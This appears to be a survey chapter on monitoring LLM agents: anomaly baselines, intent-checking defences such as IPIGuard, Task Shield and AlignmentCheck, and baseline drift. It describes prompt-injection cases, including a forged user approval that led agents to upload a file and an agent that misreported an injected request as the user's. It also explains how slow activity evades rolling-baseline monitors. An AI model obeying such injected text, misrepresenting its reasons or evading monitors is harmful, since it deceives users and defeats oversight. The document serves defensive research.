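TraceAegis produces rules that a person can read. A neural network can learn a baseline from many more measurements at once, but it is harder to inspect. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders to monitor applications in which several LLM agents work together. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network learns regularities in its training data. If it is trained only on harmless sessions, it should rebuild similar sessions well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version.

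Suppose the bookkeeping agent's longer sessions always use more tokens. An autoencoder can learn this relationship and reconstruct both numbers from a single value. It would then reconstruct a short session with a huge number of tokens inaccurately, even if the agent had produced each number in earlier sessions. Separate baselines for session length and token use would miss this unusual combination.

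LumiMAS has three detectors. The execution detector uses measurements of each agent's run, including its duration, token count and number of tools. The text detector uses an embedding of each LLM output. Both process the steps in order. The combined detector uses another autoencoder, trained on the compressed lists from the first two.

Solomon and colleagues recorded over 2,000 harmless runs of each application. They then tested the detectors on 200 runs per application, half of them with failures. The table shows recall, followed by the false positive rate, for applications running on GPT-4o-mini.

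| Type of failure | Execution | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Malicious text in the user's prompt | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Malicious text on a web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Poisoned memory | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The web-page attack was the easiest to detect, probably because it lured the agent into following one deceptive link after another, which changes the running time and the number of steps. A prompt injection that asked for a single extra email would change these much less, so the execution detector would have more difficulty finding it.

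The poisoned-memory attack put false information into a database used by agents in an estate-agency application. The agents could follow their normal steps and still produce the wrong text, which would explain why the text detector did best. The combined detector did worse than guessing because it flagged a larger share of harmless runs than of attacked ones. Adding measurements can evidently make a baseline worse if most of them are unrelated to the problem.

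The high false positive rates may partly come from how Solomon and colleagues set the thresholds. The autoencoders learned from harmless runs alone, but the researchers chose each threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set in which half the runs had failures. As in the TraceAegis test, flagging everything in such a set gives an F1 of 0.667, so for a weak detector the best threshold may be one that flags most runs. A company with few attacks would want a higher threshold, which would lower recall. It would also need examples of failures to choose a threshold by maximising F1.

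Once trained, the combined detector took an average of 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest method that used an LLM. Training takes under five minutes on a graphics processor, so most of the work is collecting thousands of harmless runs. Solomon and colleagues also found that some changes, such as replacing a tool, require retraining.

### Whose behaviour belongs in the baseline?

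A company can build a baseline for each agent, for a group of similar agents, or for each person who uses them. A baseline for one agent fits that agent best but takes longest to learn. If a company runs fifty copies of its bookkeeping agent, pooling their logs gives it fifty times as much data as it would get from one copy. The pooled baseline also covers a new copy from its first day.

Agents belong in the same group only if they behave alike, and agents with the same task may not. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that flags an agent for looking something up in its memory and then sending a message. In the harmless test sessions, agents were asked to recall stored facts and email a status update to their team. Across 4,360 such sessions with 14 models, the false positive rate depended on how the model running the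 agent tended to behave. A sensible group would therefore contain agents with the same task, tools and model.

A monitor can also combine the two kinds of baseline. One standard method smooths an agent's counts with the group's probabilities instead of adding 1 to every count. Suppose the group sends an email after 0.2% of file reads, but a new agent has done so after four of its first ten. If the monitor gives the group's habits the weight of 50 observations, it estimates the probability as (4 + 50 × 0.002)/(10 + 50), or 6.8%, and the next such email has a surprise of 3.9 bits. The group's baseline alone would give 9 bits, and the agent's own record 1.3. As the agent's record grows, its own habits gradually outweigh the group's.

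A separate baseline for each user makes more sense when people decide what the agent does. A software tester and a database administrator may use the same coding agent so differently that a baseline averaged over both would not describe either one's use accurately.

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, shows how one vendor makes this choice. It divides agents into three tiers:

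| Tier | Examples | Whose behaviour Exabeam tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots separate from company systems | ChatGPT, Gemini | The person using the chatbot |
| Agents that work across company systems | Claude Code, custom agents | The agent, through the various credentials it uses |
| "Digital workers" with their own company account | Devin, OpenClaw | The agent, as if it were an employee |

The middle tier is the hardest. An agent might use an API key for the code repository, a service account for the database and a separate address for email. These appear in the logs as three unrelated identities, each with its own baseline. Unless they are linked, a monitor can't learn that the agent usually queries the database before sending an email. Exabeam is still developing software to link such credentials.

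Most of Exabeam's baselines need about 14 days of activity, although some rules need 7 or 28 days and others need none. Rules that depend on a baseline don't raise alarms until it has enough activity. An agent that exists for only a few hours will never reach that point, and Exabeam acknowledges this gap.

### AEBA: a proposed format for sharing baselines

An agent that moves to another company's servers normally leaves its history behind. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents' behaviour and passing baselines between organisations. The second version of this internet draft came out in August 2026.

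Each AEBA event records the agent, the time, the type of action and its details. Sequence numbers and a hash chain reveal missing or altered entries, and the agent or the system running it cryptographically signs every event. From these events, a monitor would keep one baseline for roughly the past 24 hours and another for the past 90 days, and compare new behaviour with both. The 90-day baseline is meant to reveal gradual changes that the 24-hour baseline has absorbed.

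A minimal baseline record would contain:

- the number of events per minute, with the average, standard deviation and several percentiles
- the mix of event types, such as tool calls and payments
- the number of different tools used in a given time
- the cost per task, in tokens or computing
- how concentrated the agent's payments are among recipients
- the groups the agent belongs to
- the agent's usual hours, if it has any

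For payments, Sharif suggests the Herfindahl index, the sum of the suppliers' squared shares. An agent that pays four suppliers equally scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and one that pays a single supplier scores 1. All of these measures are counts and rates. AEBA also scores how likely the agent was to choose a given tool, but the minimal record has no transition probabilities, so a company that imported a baseline would learn little about the order of the agent's actions.

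A recognised authority would sign the list of agents in each group, to stop an agent from claiming to belong to a group with looser habits. Organisations would also sign the baselines they exchange and give them an expiry date.

The monitor then gives each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, based on the event rate, the mix of events, the choice of tool and the behaviour of the group. A score of 1 is the largest deviation recorded while the baseline was forming, so an event slightly stranger than anything in that period would get the same score as one much stranger. Each vendor also chooses how to weight the four parts, so two products could both follow the draft and score the same event differently.

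Sharif's worked example is a shopping agent that makes 95% of its payments through Stripe, usually for around $40, and produces about eight events a minute. A prompt injection makes it repeatedly try to send $5,000 to a new recipient for 30 seconds, through a payment system it rarely uses. Almost any baseline would catch this, because the recipient, payment system, event rate and mix of events all change at once. A single $45 payment to a new recipient through Stripe would be a harder test.

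The example is invented, and neither the draft nor Exabeam's white paper reports a recall or a false positive rate, so they show what people intend to build but not whether it detects attacks accurately. Sharif's draft also has no official standing so far. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, listed the April version as an individual's draft outside its publication streams. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author updates it.

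## How can a monitor judge an agent doing a task it has never done before?

A monitor can judge an unfamiliar task by comparing the agent's actions with its instruction instead of with its past sessions. The monitor can work out in advance which tools the task needs, check each action against the request, or have an LLM judge read the whole session. Such checks stopped most prompt injections in tests where the task's steps were predictable. They are much less reliable when the instruction is vague, or when the agent finds out what to do only after it has started.

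Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "push my fix for the login bug", which means uploading the changed code to the team's shared repository. The agent reads a few files, exports the company's product plans as a PDF to a shared folder, and never pushes the code. *Introducing Intent Security*, from the security vendor Lasso, uses a similar example and treats the export as a mismatch with the request, regardless of what the agent has done before. A baseline of the agent's past behaviour would probably miss the export if the agent exported PDFs every day.

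### Planning the tool calls in advance

Some tasks are predictable enough to plan before the agent starts. In *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes a tool dependency graph from the user's instruction, a description of each tool and trusted background such as the user's profile. Each point in the graph is a tool call, and an arrow means that one call depends on another's result. For the login fix, the graph might run from `list_changes` to `run_tests` to `git_push`. If an argument depends on an earlier result, the LLM marks it as unknown, and the agent fills it in when the result arrives.

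The agent then has to follow the graph. Because the plan is complete before the agent reads any outside material, an instruction hidden in a repository file can't add a call to `export_pdf`. IPIGuard is more a control than a detector, because it limits what the agent can do. A monitor could use the same graph as a baseline and raise an alarm at any call outside it.

A completely fixed plan is too rigid for many tasks, so IPIGuard lets the agent add calls that only read information. In one comparison, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 69% of harmless tasks with this exception and 52% without it. The IPIGuard paper's claim that these extra calls are safe because they change nothing seems too optimistic, since a request to read something can also send data out. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel agent that follows a hidden prompt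 and requests a web page whose address contains a summary of the user's chat history. The request delivers that summary to the attacker.

A plan also can't exclude an attack that uses a tool the task needs. If the user asks the bookkeeping agent to pay an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to pay someone else, both payments use `send_money`. IPIGuard therefore prompts the LLM to turn any instruction it finds in a tool's result into a new call and leave the planned call unchanged. IPIGuard doesn't run the new call but returns an invented result, so the LLM treats the instruction as dealt with. In the same comparison, this method cut the share of successful attacks from 4.8% to 0.6%.

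IPIGuard's extra safety roughly doubles the running time. On GPT-4o-mini, the average task took 13.9 seconds with IPIGuard and 7.1 seconds without it, and the input grew from 6,165 to 14,605 tokens.

### Checking each action against the request

*Task Shield*, an early system from December 2024, tests whether an action serves the user's goals rather than whether it looks harmful, and it needs no plan. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Task Shield* that an LLM extracts the goals from the user's messages and any instructions from the agent's messages and the tools' results. The LLM then scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each goal. If the user wants to book a meeting room, for example, checking which rooms are free gets a high score.

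If an action's scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks it and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals. The agent can then try again. Exporting the product plans contributes nothing to pushing a login fix, so Task Shield should block the export.

The IPIGuard and Task Shield papers both used AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat applications. Pairing the tasks with injected instructions gives 629 attack cases. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini under the strongest attack both papers tried. Tool Filter is a simpler defence that chooses in advance which tools a task needs and withholds the rest.

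| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 49.9% | 68.0% |
| Tool Filter | 4.9% | 55.2% | 61.9% |
| Task Shield | 2.2% | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| IPIGuard | 0.6% | 57.1% | 67.0% |

IPIGuard let through about four attacks and Task Shield about 14, so both did well. On GPT-4o, which was more vulnerable, Task Shield cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 2.1%. Jia and colleagues give no timings, but Task Shield makes extra LLM calls for every message, and they cite the cost of these calls as a reason for testing on only one benchmark.

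The attacks in these tests used fixed wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that other defences with good scores against AgentDojo's fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks when the attacker could revise the wording after each attempt. The low figures in the table may therefore not hold against a persistent attacker.

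AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security software for agents. After each action, a large LLM acting as a judge receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action. Its prompt instructs it to flag an action only if it is clearly unrelated to the request and has some effect, and to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. The judge outputs a short explanation and a verdict of true or false.

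The judge doesn't receive the tools' results. This makes it harder for an instruction hidden in them to influence the judge as well as the agent, but it also prevents the judge from reading a legitimate instruction in a file.

Meta's own test used 300 harmless and 300 attacked scenarios on a simulated smartphone, with seven kinds of injection. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged over 83% of the attacked scenarios and 2.5% of the harmless ones. The smallest models flagged far more harmless scenarios, which suggests the method depends on a capable judge and that today's stronger models might do better.

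False alarms were more common on AgentDojo. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten models and counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged the run. Successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, but completed tasks also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. AlignmentCheck therefore wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs in which the agent completed its task.

In a published example, two of these checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds. At those speeds, the checks would add roughly four to seven seconds to a session with five tool calls.

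### Reading the whole session

A judge that reads a whole session can find problems that no single action reveals. In the login example, it might find the line in a repository file instructing the agent to export the product plans. AgentSight's second LLM looks for such problems in a combined record of messages and system events. TraceAegis also uses an LLM, but it checks sessions against rules learned from earlier ones, so it is of little use for a new workflow.

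*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) monitors teams of agents. Before the team starts, an LLM uses each agent's role and list of tools to predict normal and dangerous routes through the team, and security experts correct the predictions. As the team works, SentinelAgent turns the messages and tool calls into a graph, checks each agent and message with specialised models, including LlamaFirewall, and looks for the dangerous routes. Its alerts identify the agent, message or route at fault. If a route looks dangerous but none of its steps does, a person reviews it.

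The evidence for SentinelAgent consists of two case studies. In one, an email got an automated assistant to forward a message with a malicious link. Harmless automatic replies can take the same route through the team of agents, so SentinelAgent needed the content of the messages to distinguish them from the attack. He et al. report that it detected the staged attacks, but give no recall or false positive rate. They expect considerable overhead for long sessions or large teams, but don't measure it.

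In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do the monitoring. They started with correct sessions from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. They then inserted an error into a copy of each session and had an LLM write the steps that followed. Some errors made the task fail, some wasted effort, and some made the agent continue when it should have stopped. This gave 63,484 sessions, half of them abnormal.

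TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, trained to read a task and the agent's steps so far and label them normal or abnormal. If they are abnormal, it also gives the number of the first bad step. It can check the session every few steps, stop the agent and return it to the point before the error.

On sessions kept out of training, TrajAD had a recall of 82% and a precision of 83%, compared with 69% and 79% for the same model without special training. The difference was larger for finding the error, where TrajAD identified both the step and its content in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the model without special training.

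In another test, closer to the problem of a new task, the researchers trained TrajAD without any tasks set in a simulated physical environment, such as household chores, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% it reached when training included them, while the untrained model scored 70.9%. It found the exact error less often when the tasks were unfamiliar, 38% of the time compared with 53%.

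This is encouraging, but an LLM wrote the later steps of the abnormal sessions, while the normal ones came from an existing collection. TrajAD could have learned to recognise the LLM's style, which would also help it on new tasks. The abnormal sessions contain mistakes and wasted effort, not attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are poor at this work and that size doesn't help, but the largest model they tried had eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

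### When the export is legitimate

Suppose the developer instead says, "Push my fix for the login bug and save the release notes as a PDF," and the agent calls `export_pdf` on the release notes. IPIGuard's graph would now include the export, Task Shield would give it a high score, and AlignmentCheck or a judge reading the session should let it pass. A baseline of habits would probably treat this export like the earlier one, since the agent used the same tool in both.

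However, a monitor that checked only tool names would miss it if the agent exported the product plans under this new instruction. IPIGuard also plans the arguments, and the LLM judges receive them, so these systems might detect the wrong document.

The instruction "Push my fix and follow the release checklist" is a harder case. The checklist is a file in the repository, and one of its items is to export the release notes. A plan written before the agent opens the file can't include the export, and IPIGuard wouldn't let the agent add it later, because exporting creates a file. AlignmentCheck's judge doesn't receive the text of the checklist, so its verdict may depend on whether the agent mentions the checklist in its reasoning. A judge with the complete session can read the item, but it must still decide whether the team or an attacker added it.

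### Vague tasks and unforeseen steps

The main objection to these methods, which the checklist illustrates, is that a monitor that compares actions with the instruction may stop an agent for taking useful steps the instruction didn't mention. People give vague instructions, and a good agent often takes steps that nobody could have listed beforehand.

AgentDojo hardly tests this, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Paying a bill from a named file, for instance, takes one call to read the file and another to send the money, and a planner can predict both. A defence that makes the agent keep to its first plan will therefore seem safe on AgentDojo without seeming to hinder the agent's work.

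The benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require the agent to replan. They involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily errands. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Each task also depends on a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. Combining the tasks with injected instructions gave 560 attack cases.

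Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing its job. The agent completed far fewer tasks with the three defences that rely heavily on an initial plan (Tool Filter, CaMeL and DRIFT). Two filters that look for instructions in outside text, ProtectAI and PIGuard, couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, and the share of tasks completed fell almost to zero. This is strong evidence that good results on AgentDojo don't carry over to open-ended work.

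The IPIGuard and Task Shield papers disagree about how to handle tasks that require an agent to act on outside text. Suppose a user says, "Complete my to-do list", and the list includes paying the electricity bill. Under Task Shield's definition, the payment serves the user's goal because the user asked for everything on the list. The IPIGuard paper argues that people shouldn't give agents instructions like this. Once a user authorises an agent to act on outside text, an item added by an attacker looks just as authorised as a real one.

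Task Shield's approach gives anyone who can edit the list some control over the agent, while IPIGuard's approach rules out much of what people want agents to do.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that a monitor can do more than allow or block a request. It could pause and tell the developer that the agent is trying to export the release notes because of an item in the checklist. Or it could look for more context, such as who last edited the file. Snowflake, a data company, uses a judge to review suspicious sessions and gives it information about people's roles and what they are authorised to do.

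Asking for approval works only if the answer comes from the user. In SentinelAgent's other case study, a user asked a team of agents to open a text file and process its content. According to the file, the only way to read it was to run it as a program. The file also contained a forged conversation in which the user approved this with a "yes". The agents ran the program, which uploaded another file from the user's machine to a remote server. A monitor should therefore ask the user through a separate channel that text the agent reads cannot imitate.

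Approval also takes up people's time. An agent doing AgentDyn's tasks would meet at least one unforeseen step in every session, and a user who gets several requests an hour may stop reading them. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and messages to outsiders. The tests of IPIGuard, Task Shield and AlignmentCheck had no human approver, so they don't show how much safety or usefulness approval would add.

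### When is an LLM judge worth its cost?

An LLM judge is most useful when an action's purpose determines whether it is harmful. *AgentTrust* (2026) compared fixed rules with four LLM judges from two providers on a set of actions that were mainly attacks of this kind. The rules classified 48.1% of the actions correctly, while the judges classified 83.6–85.2% correctly and blocked almost no harmless ones.

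The gain was smaller where rules worked well. On a separate set of 630 actions, rules alone missed 6.1% of the harmful ones. Adding a judge, and using its verdict only when it was confident, reduced this to 0.9%, while the false positive rate stayed at 2.1%.

Checking every action can use many tokens because the judge has to reread the earlier steps each time. In a session with 40 steps of 500 tokens each, reading everything once at the end takes 20,000 tokens, but rereading everything so far after each step takes 410,000. AlignmentCheck uses fewer tokens by shortening the record, at the risk of dropping an early step that matters. Waiting until the end also uses fewer tokens, but by then the agent may have sent the file.

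A company can also judge only the actions that could do serious damage, an approach Meta is exploring for AlignmentCheck. Lasso advertises blocking in under 50 milliseconds and a false positive rate as low as 0.07%, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured either figure.

### Actions and motives

A monitor can see from the log that the developer asked for a push and the agent exported the product plans, but not whether the agent wanted to leak them. A prompt injection, a misunderstanding or a faulty tool description could have caused the same export. Vendors often call comparing the request with the action a check of "intent", but it only checks whether the two match.

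AlignmentCheck's judge also reads the agent's written reasoning, which can give a good clue about why the agent is acting. For example, the agent may write that it is transferring money because a website told it to. But the reasoning is also text the model generated, and it may be wrong.

In one of Meta's examples, a user asked an agent to buy Halloween costumes, and a tool result contained an injected request to list saved apartments. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had changed their mind, then listed the apartments. Someone who relied on that reasoning would conclude that the agent was obeying its user, but the record of who sent each message shows that the request came from the tool result.

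An analyst should treat a judge's explanation as cautiously as the agent's own. All six Llama models that examined the apartment case correctly flagged it, but the smallest gave the wrong reason. It cited the agent's search for costumes, which the user had requested. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested models on finding errors. Some models often named the right step without identifying what was wrong with it. They scored up to about 71.5% when they only had to name the step, but lower when they also had to describe the error. After an alarm, the analyst should therefore check the request and the tool calls before accepting the judge's account of why the agent acted.

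## What happens to a baseline when the agent or its work changes?

A baseline becomes less accurate when the agent or its work changes. If the baseline stays fixed, the monitor eventually raises alarms about legitimate new behaviour. Updating it automatically from recent behaviour is risky because an attacker who increases their activity slowly can shift the baseline until the attack counts as normal.

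### Where drift comes from

Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts making twice as many tool calls a day. The provider may have released a new model, or a developer may have edited the agent's instructions or added a tool. A second department may have started using the agent, or it may be the end of the tax year. An outsider with the agent's credentials could also be adding a few calls each day. The count alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, but other parts of the record might be.

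| Source of drift | Signs in requests and tool calls | Signs in packets |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A new model name, if the provider changes it; different tool calls | Different sizes and timing of replies |
| Edited prompt | The new instructions | Slightly longer or shorter requests |
| Added tool | A new entry in the list of tools, then calls to it | A new destination, if the tool contacts one |
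| Different users | New kinds of task; the user's name, if the log includes it | A different mix of traffic |
| Seasonal work | More sessions, or tasks tied to a date | More traffic |
| Memories stored over long use | The memories, if the program puts them in the request; changed arguments | Usually very little |
| Gradual harmful activity | Extra calls or altered arguments, each of which may look ordinary | More data or a new destination, unless the activity uses a familiar service |

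When an agent or its work changes, the agent's requests often contain the cause, such as an edited prompt or stored memories, while network packets mostly show the effects. A trace that omits the text of messages will not contain the prompt or memories.

Packets can still give a useful hint that an agent's model or work has changed. Pouryousef and colleagues built a classifier that told ten models apart. It also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to, with a mean accuracy of 76.7%. Rewording the prompts made the models harder to recognise but didn't hide them completely. A packet-level monitor might therefore detect a switch to a very different model, although two versions of the same model could be harder to distinguish. The ANT benchmark can't show how quickly a packet baseline becomes outdated, because Li and colleagues divided its sessions at random rather than by date.

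### How much does a new model change tool use?

The best measurements come from coding agents. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared successive models on the same 110 programming tasks, with the same agent program and five runs per task.

| Model | Tool calls per task | File reads that used a line-range command | Test runs that used the "quiet" option |
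|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 6.9% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.8 | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.2 | 61.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 57.7% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.4 | 53.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 87.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 76.4% | 99.4% |

Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol nearly halved the number of calls. The Claude results show why one measure isn't enough. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 made almost the same number of calls but read files and ran tests very differently. A baseline of call counts wouldn't distinguish them, but a baseline of arguments would probably flag most of Opus 5's sessions.

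A model's settings affect its baseline about as much as its version does. When GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, which controls how much it works on a problem, was raised from medium to the highest level tested, its calls rose from 24.2 to 43.4. A company can make such a change by accident. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a program that doesn't specify a level moves from medium to high when it switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. At higher levels, Fable 5.2 also sometimes started subagents to review its own work, which its predecessor didn't do on the same tasks. A monitor could easily mistake these subagents for unauthorised agents.

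A newer model isn't always more active than the one it replaces. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that in long tasks Fable 5.1 may make one tool call at a time where Fable 5 made several at once, and that it searches less often at low effort.

The effect of an update can also depend on which tools the agent has. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made almost the same number of calls in Badertdinov and Golubev's test. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gave agents tools for looking up records of earlier tasks. GPT-5.4 used these tools 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 used them 6.41 times. The two models used the tools for their current surroundings about equally often.

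Some drift is temporary. In the same experiment, agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before a change in their surroundings, 12.70 on the first task it affected and 11.21 by the fourth. A baseline learned immediately after a change could therefore reflect a few days of adjustment rather than the agent's usual behaviour after it adapts.

Ordinary variation can look like drift too. Badertdinov and Golubev tested this by splitting each agent's runs in half and comparing the halves on six measures. At least one measure differed significantly in 31% of the comparisons, but three or more differed in only 0.8%. When they compared different models that used the same agent program and had nearly equal success rates, three or more measures differed in 97% of pairs. A company testing for drift on several measures could reduce false alarms by requiring more than one to change.

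### Updates that nobody announces

A company can't prepare for a model update it doesn't know about. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the token probabilities the model returned. The test reported a change only when the probabilities shifted far more than usual for that service. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. However, a shift in token probabilities does not necessarily change which tools an agent chooses.

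Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4o as an evaluator. An effect found in May 2026 did not appear in any of the eight repeat runs in June, which used the same procedure and dated model version. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update. This is a single case and didn't involve tool calls, but it suggests that a monitor shouldn't rely on the model's name alone to detect updates.

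### Prompts, tools and memories

Small edits by the company can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new model can. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), three wordings of the same tool's description led Phi-4 to call the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of runs. Phi-4 is a small model, and the leading models may be less sensitive, but a developer who rewords a description could still cause a burst of alarms.

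Agents also change as they gain experience. *A Self-Evolving Agentic Framework for Metasurface Inverse Design* (2026) studied a coding agent that saved skills from earlier work on designing optical surfaces. On familiar types of task, the agent came to make fewer calls, with less reading and relatively more writing. On new types of task, the shift was smaller and less regular. This drift is healthy, since the agent no longer needs to explore as much.

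Other memories can make an agent's work worse. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models stored facts about a user's private life, such as a dislike of waiting, and then an unrelated professional task. In one scenario, the user's habit of skimming novels could lead the agent to choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

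Across 105 scenarios, 38–83% of the important settings changed for the worse, depending on the model. With neutral memories, the figure was 5–12%. These are worst-case results, because an LLM rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximise the effect. The scenarios used invented tools, but the effect also occurs in real ones. A scan of 6,062 public MCP tools flagged 10% as having settings that memories might influence. Dabas and colleagues tested 50 of the flagged tools and produced the effect in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

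A baseline of tool names would miss this kind of drift, because the agent still calls the right tool. *DriftGuard* (2026), a detector for drift caused by memory, therefore checks separately for changes in the tool, its arguments and the order of execution. Dabas and colleagues found that a small share of biased memories could have nearly the full effect, so one new memory might change an agent's behaviour suddenly.

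*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, with long use, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. This figure comes from 847 simulated workflows, not from agents in real use, so it mainly reflects the assumptions of the simulation. The paper's measures may be more useful. They compare, across periods, how often an agent chose each tool, the order of its calls and the values of its arguments.

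### Frozen and rolling baselines

A simple example shows why it matters whether a baseline is updated. An agent has been making 50 calls a day, and from day 1 the number grows by two each day. Two monitors each raise an alarm when a day's calls are more than 30 above the mean. One keeps the original mean of 50. The other uses a rolling mean. After checking each day's calls, it moves the mean 10% of the way towards that day's value.

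| Day | Calls | Above the frozen mean | Rolling mean before the day's update | Above the rolling mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 70 | 20 | 57 | 13 |
| 16 | 82 | 32 (alarm) | 66 | 16 |
| 30 | 110 | 60 (alarm) | 91 | 19 |
| 60 | 170 | 120 (alarm) | 150 | 20 |

The frozen mean sets off an alarm on day 16 and every day after that, but the rolling mean never does, even though use has more than tripled. The rolling mean settles 20 calls behind because a 10% step across that gap is two calls, the same as the daily growth. In general, the gap settles at the daily growth divided by the step size, so with the rolling mean this monitor would never detect steady growth of three calls a day or less.

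The right monitor depends on why the number of calls is growing. If the company is gaining customers, the frozen mean produces a false alarm every day. If someone with stolen credentials is making the extra calls, they will have made 3,660 by day 60 without triggering an alarm from the rolling mean.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends rolling baselines, built from two to four weeks of measurements for each agent. The baseline is then updated over a weekly window if developers are still changing the agent, or a monthly or longer window if it is stable. The document warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

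AWS gives no experimental evidence for these intervals, and the choice can determine whether an alarm is raised. In the example, the mean of the previous seven days would be only 8 calls below the current day's count. The mean of the previous 30 days would be up to 31 calls below it, enough to raise an alarm starting on day 26. A weekly window may suit an agent under development because it adapts quickly, but it also lets an attacker change the agent's behaviour faster without raising an alarm.

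Neither window handles seasonal work well. Two weeks of data may not include a month-end, and a monthly window won't include the previous tax year. The company should compare the bookkeeping agent's year-end work with the same period a year earlier, if it has the records. The same problem occurs with people. Help Net Security quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users may return after six months or a year away, which is unusual but part of their job.

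### When harmful activity becomes part of the baseline

A baseline becomes contaminated when the monitor learns from harmful behaviour. This can happen in the first weeks, if someone has already compromised the agent, or later, through updates. One harmful session may be enough in some systems. In TraceAegis, for instance, new data never removes a learned relation.

Even an attack that sets off an alarm can contaminate a rolling mean. If calls jump from 50 to 100 a day and stay there, the rolling monitor in the example raises an alarm for five days. It stops on the sixth because the mean has moved close enough to the new level, whether or not anyone has investigated. Leaving flagged days out of the mean prevents this, but then a legitimate jump causes alarms until somebody intervenes. Excluding them also doesn't help with growth too slow to be flagged.

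Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, point out that attackers can spread their activity over time so that it never departs far enough from recent behaviour to be flagged. They tested the detector in OpenSearch, a log-analysis program, on 75 login scenarios. The detector learns from a continuous stream of measurements, and it missed 74.5% of the abnormal scenarios, including 17 of the 20 borderline cases. The test shows that such a detector can be weak against subtle misuse, but the scenarios didn't involve LLM agents, and the results don't show how many misses came from contamination of the baseline.

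### Keeping a fixed reference and adding up small changes

The simplest protection is to keep a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline. The rolling baseline detects sudden changes, while the reference shows how much the agent's behaviour has changed in total. In the example, the company could treat the alarm on day 16 as a reason to review the growth and use the rolling mean for urgent alarms.

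The reference baseline has to stay fixed. Sharif's AEBA draft pairs a 24-hour baseline with a 90-day one, but a 90-day average also shifts as use changes. If an agent's daily calls grew by half a call each day, the average would stay only about 23 calls below current use, and use could rise from 50 to about 230 calls a day in a year without an alarm.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, detects slow changes sooner by adding up small deviations. Suppose the agent's daily calls have a reference mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each day the monitor subtracts the mean and an allowance of 5 for ordinary variation from the number of calls, then adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. If the total exceeds 50, the monitor raises an alarm.

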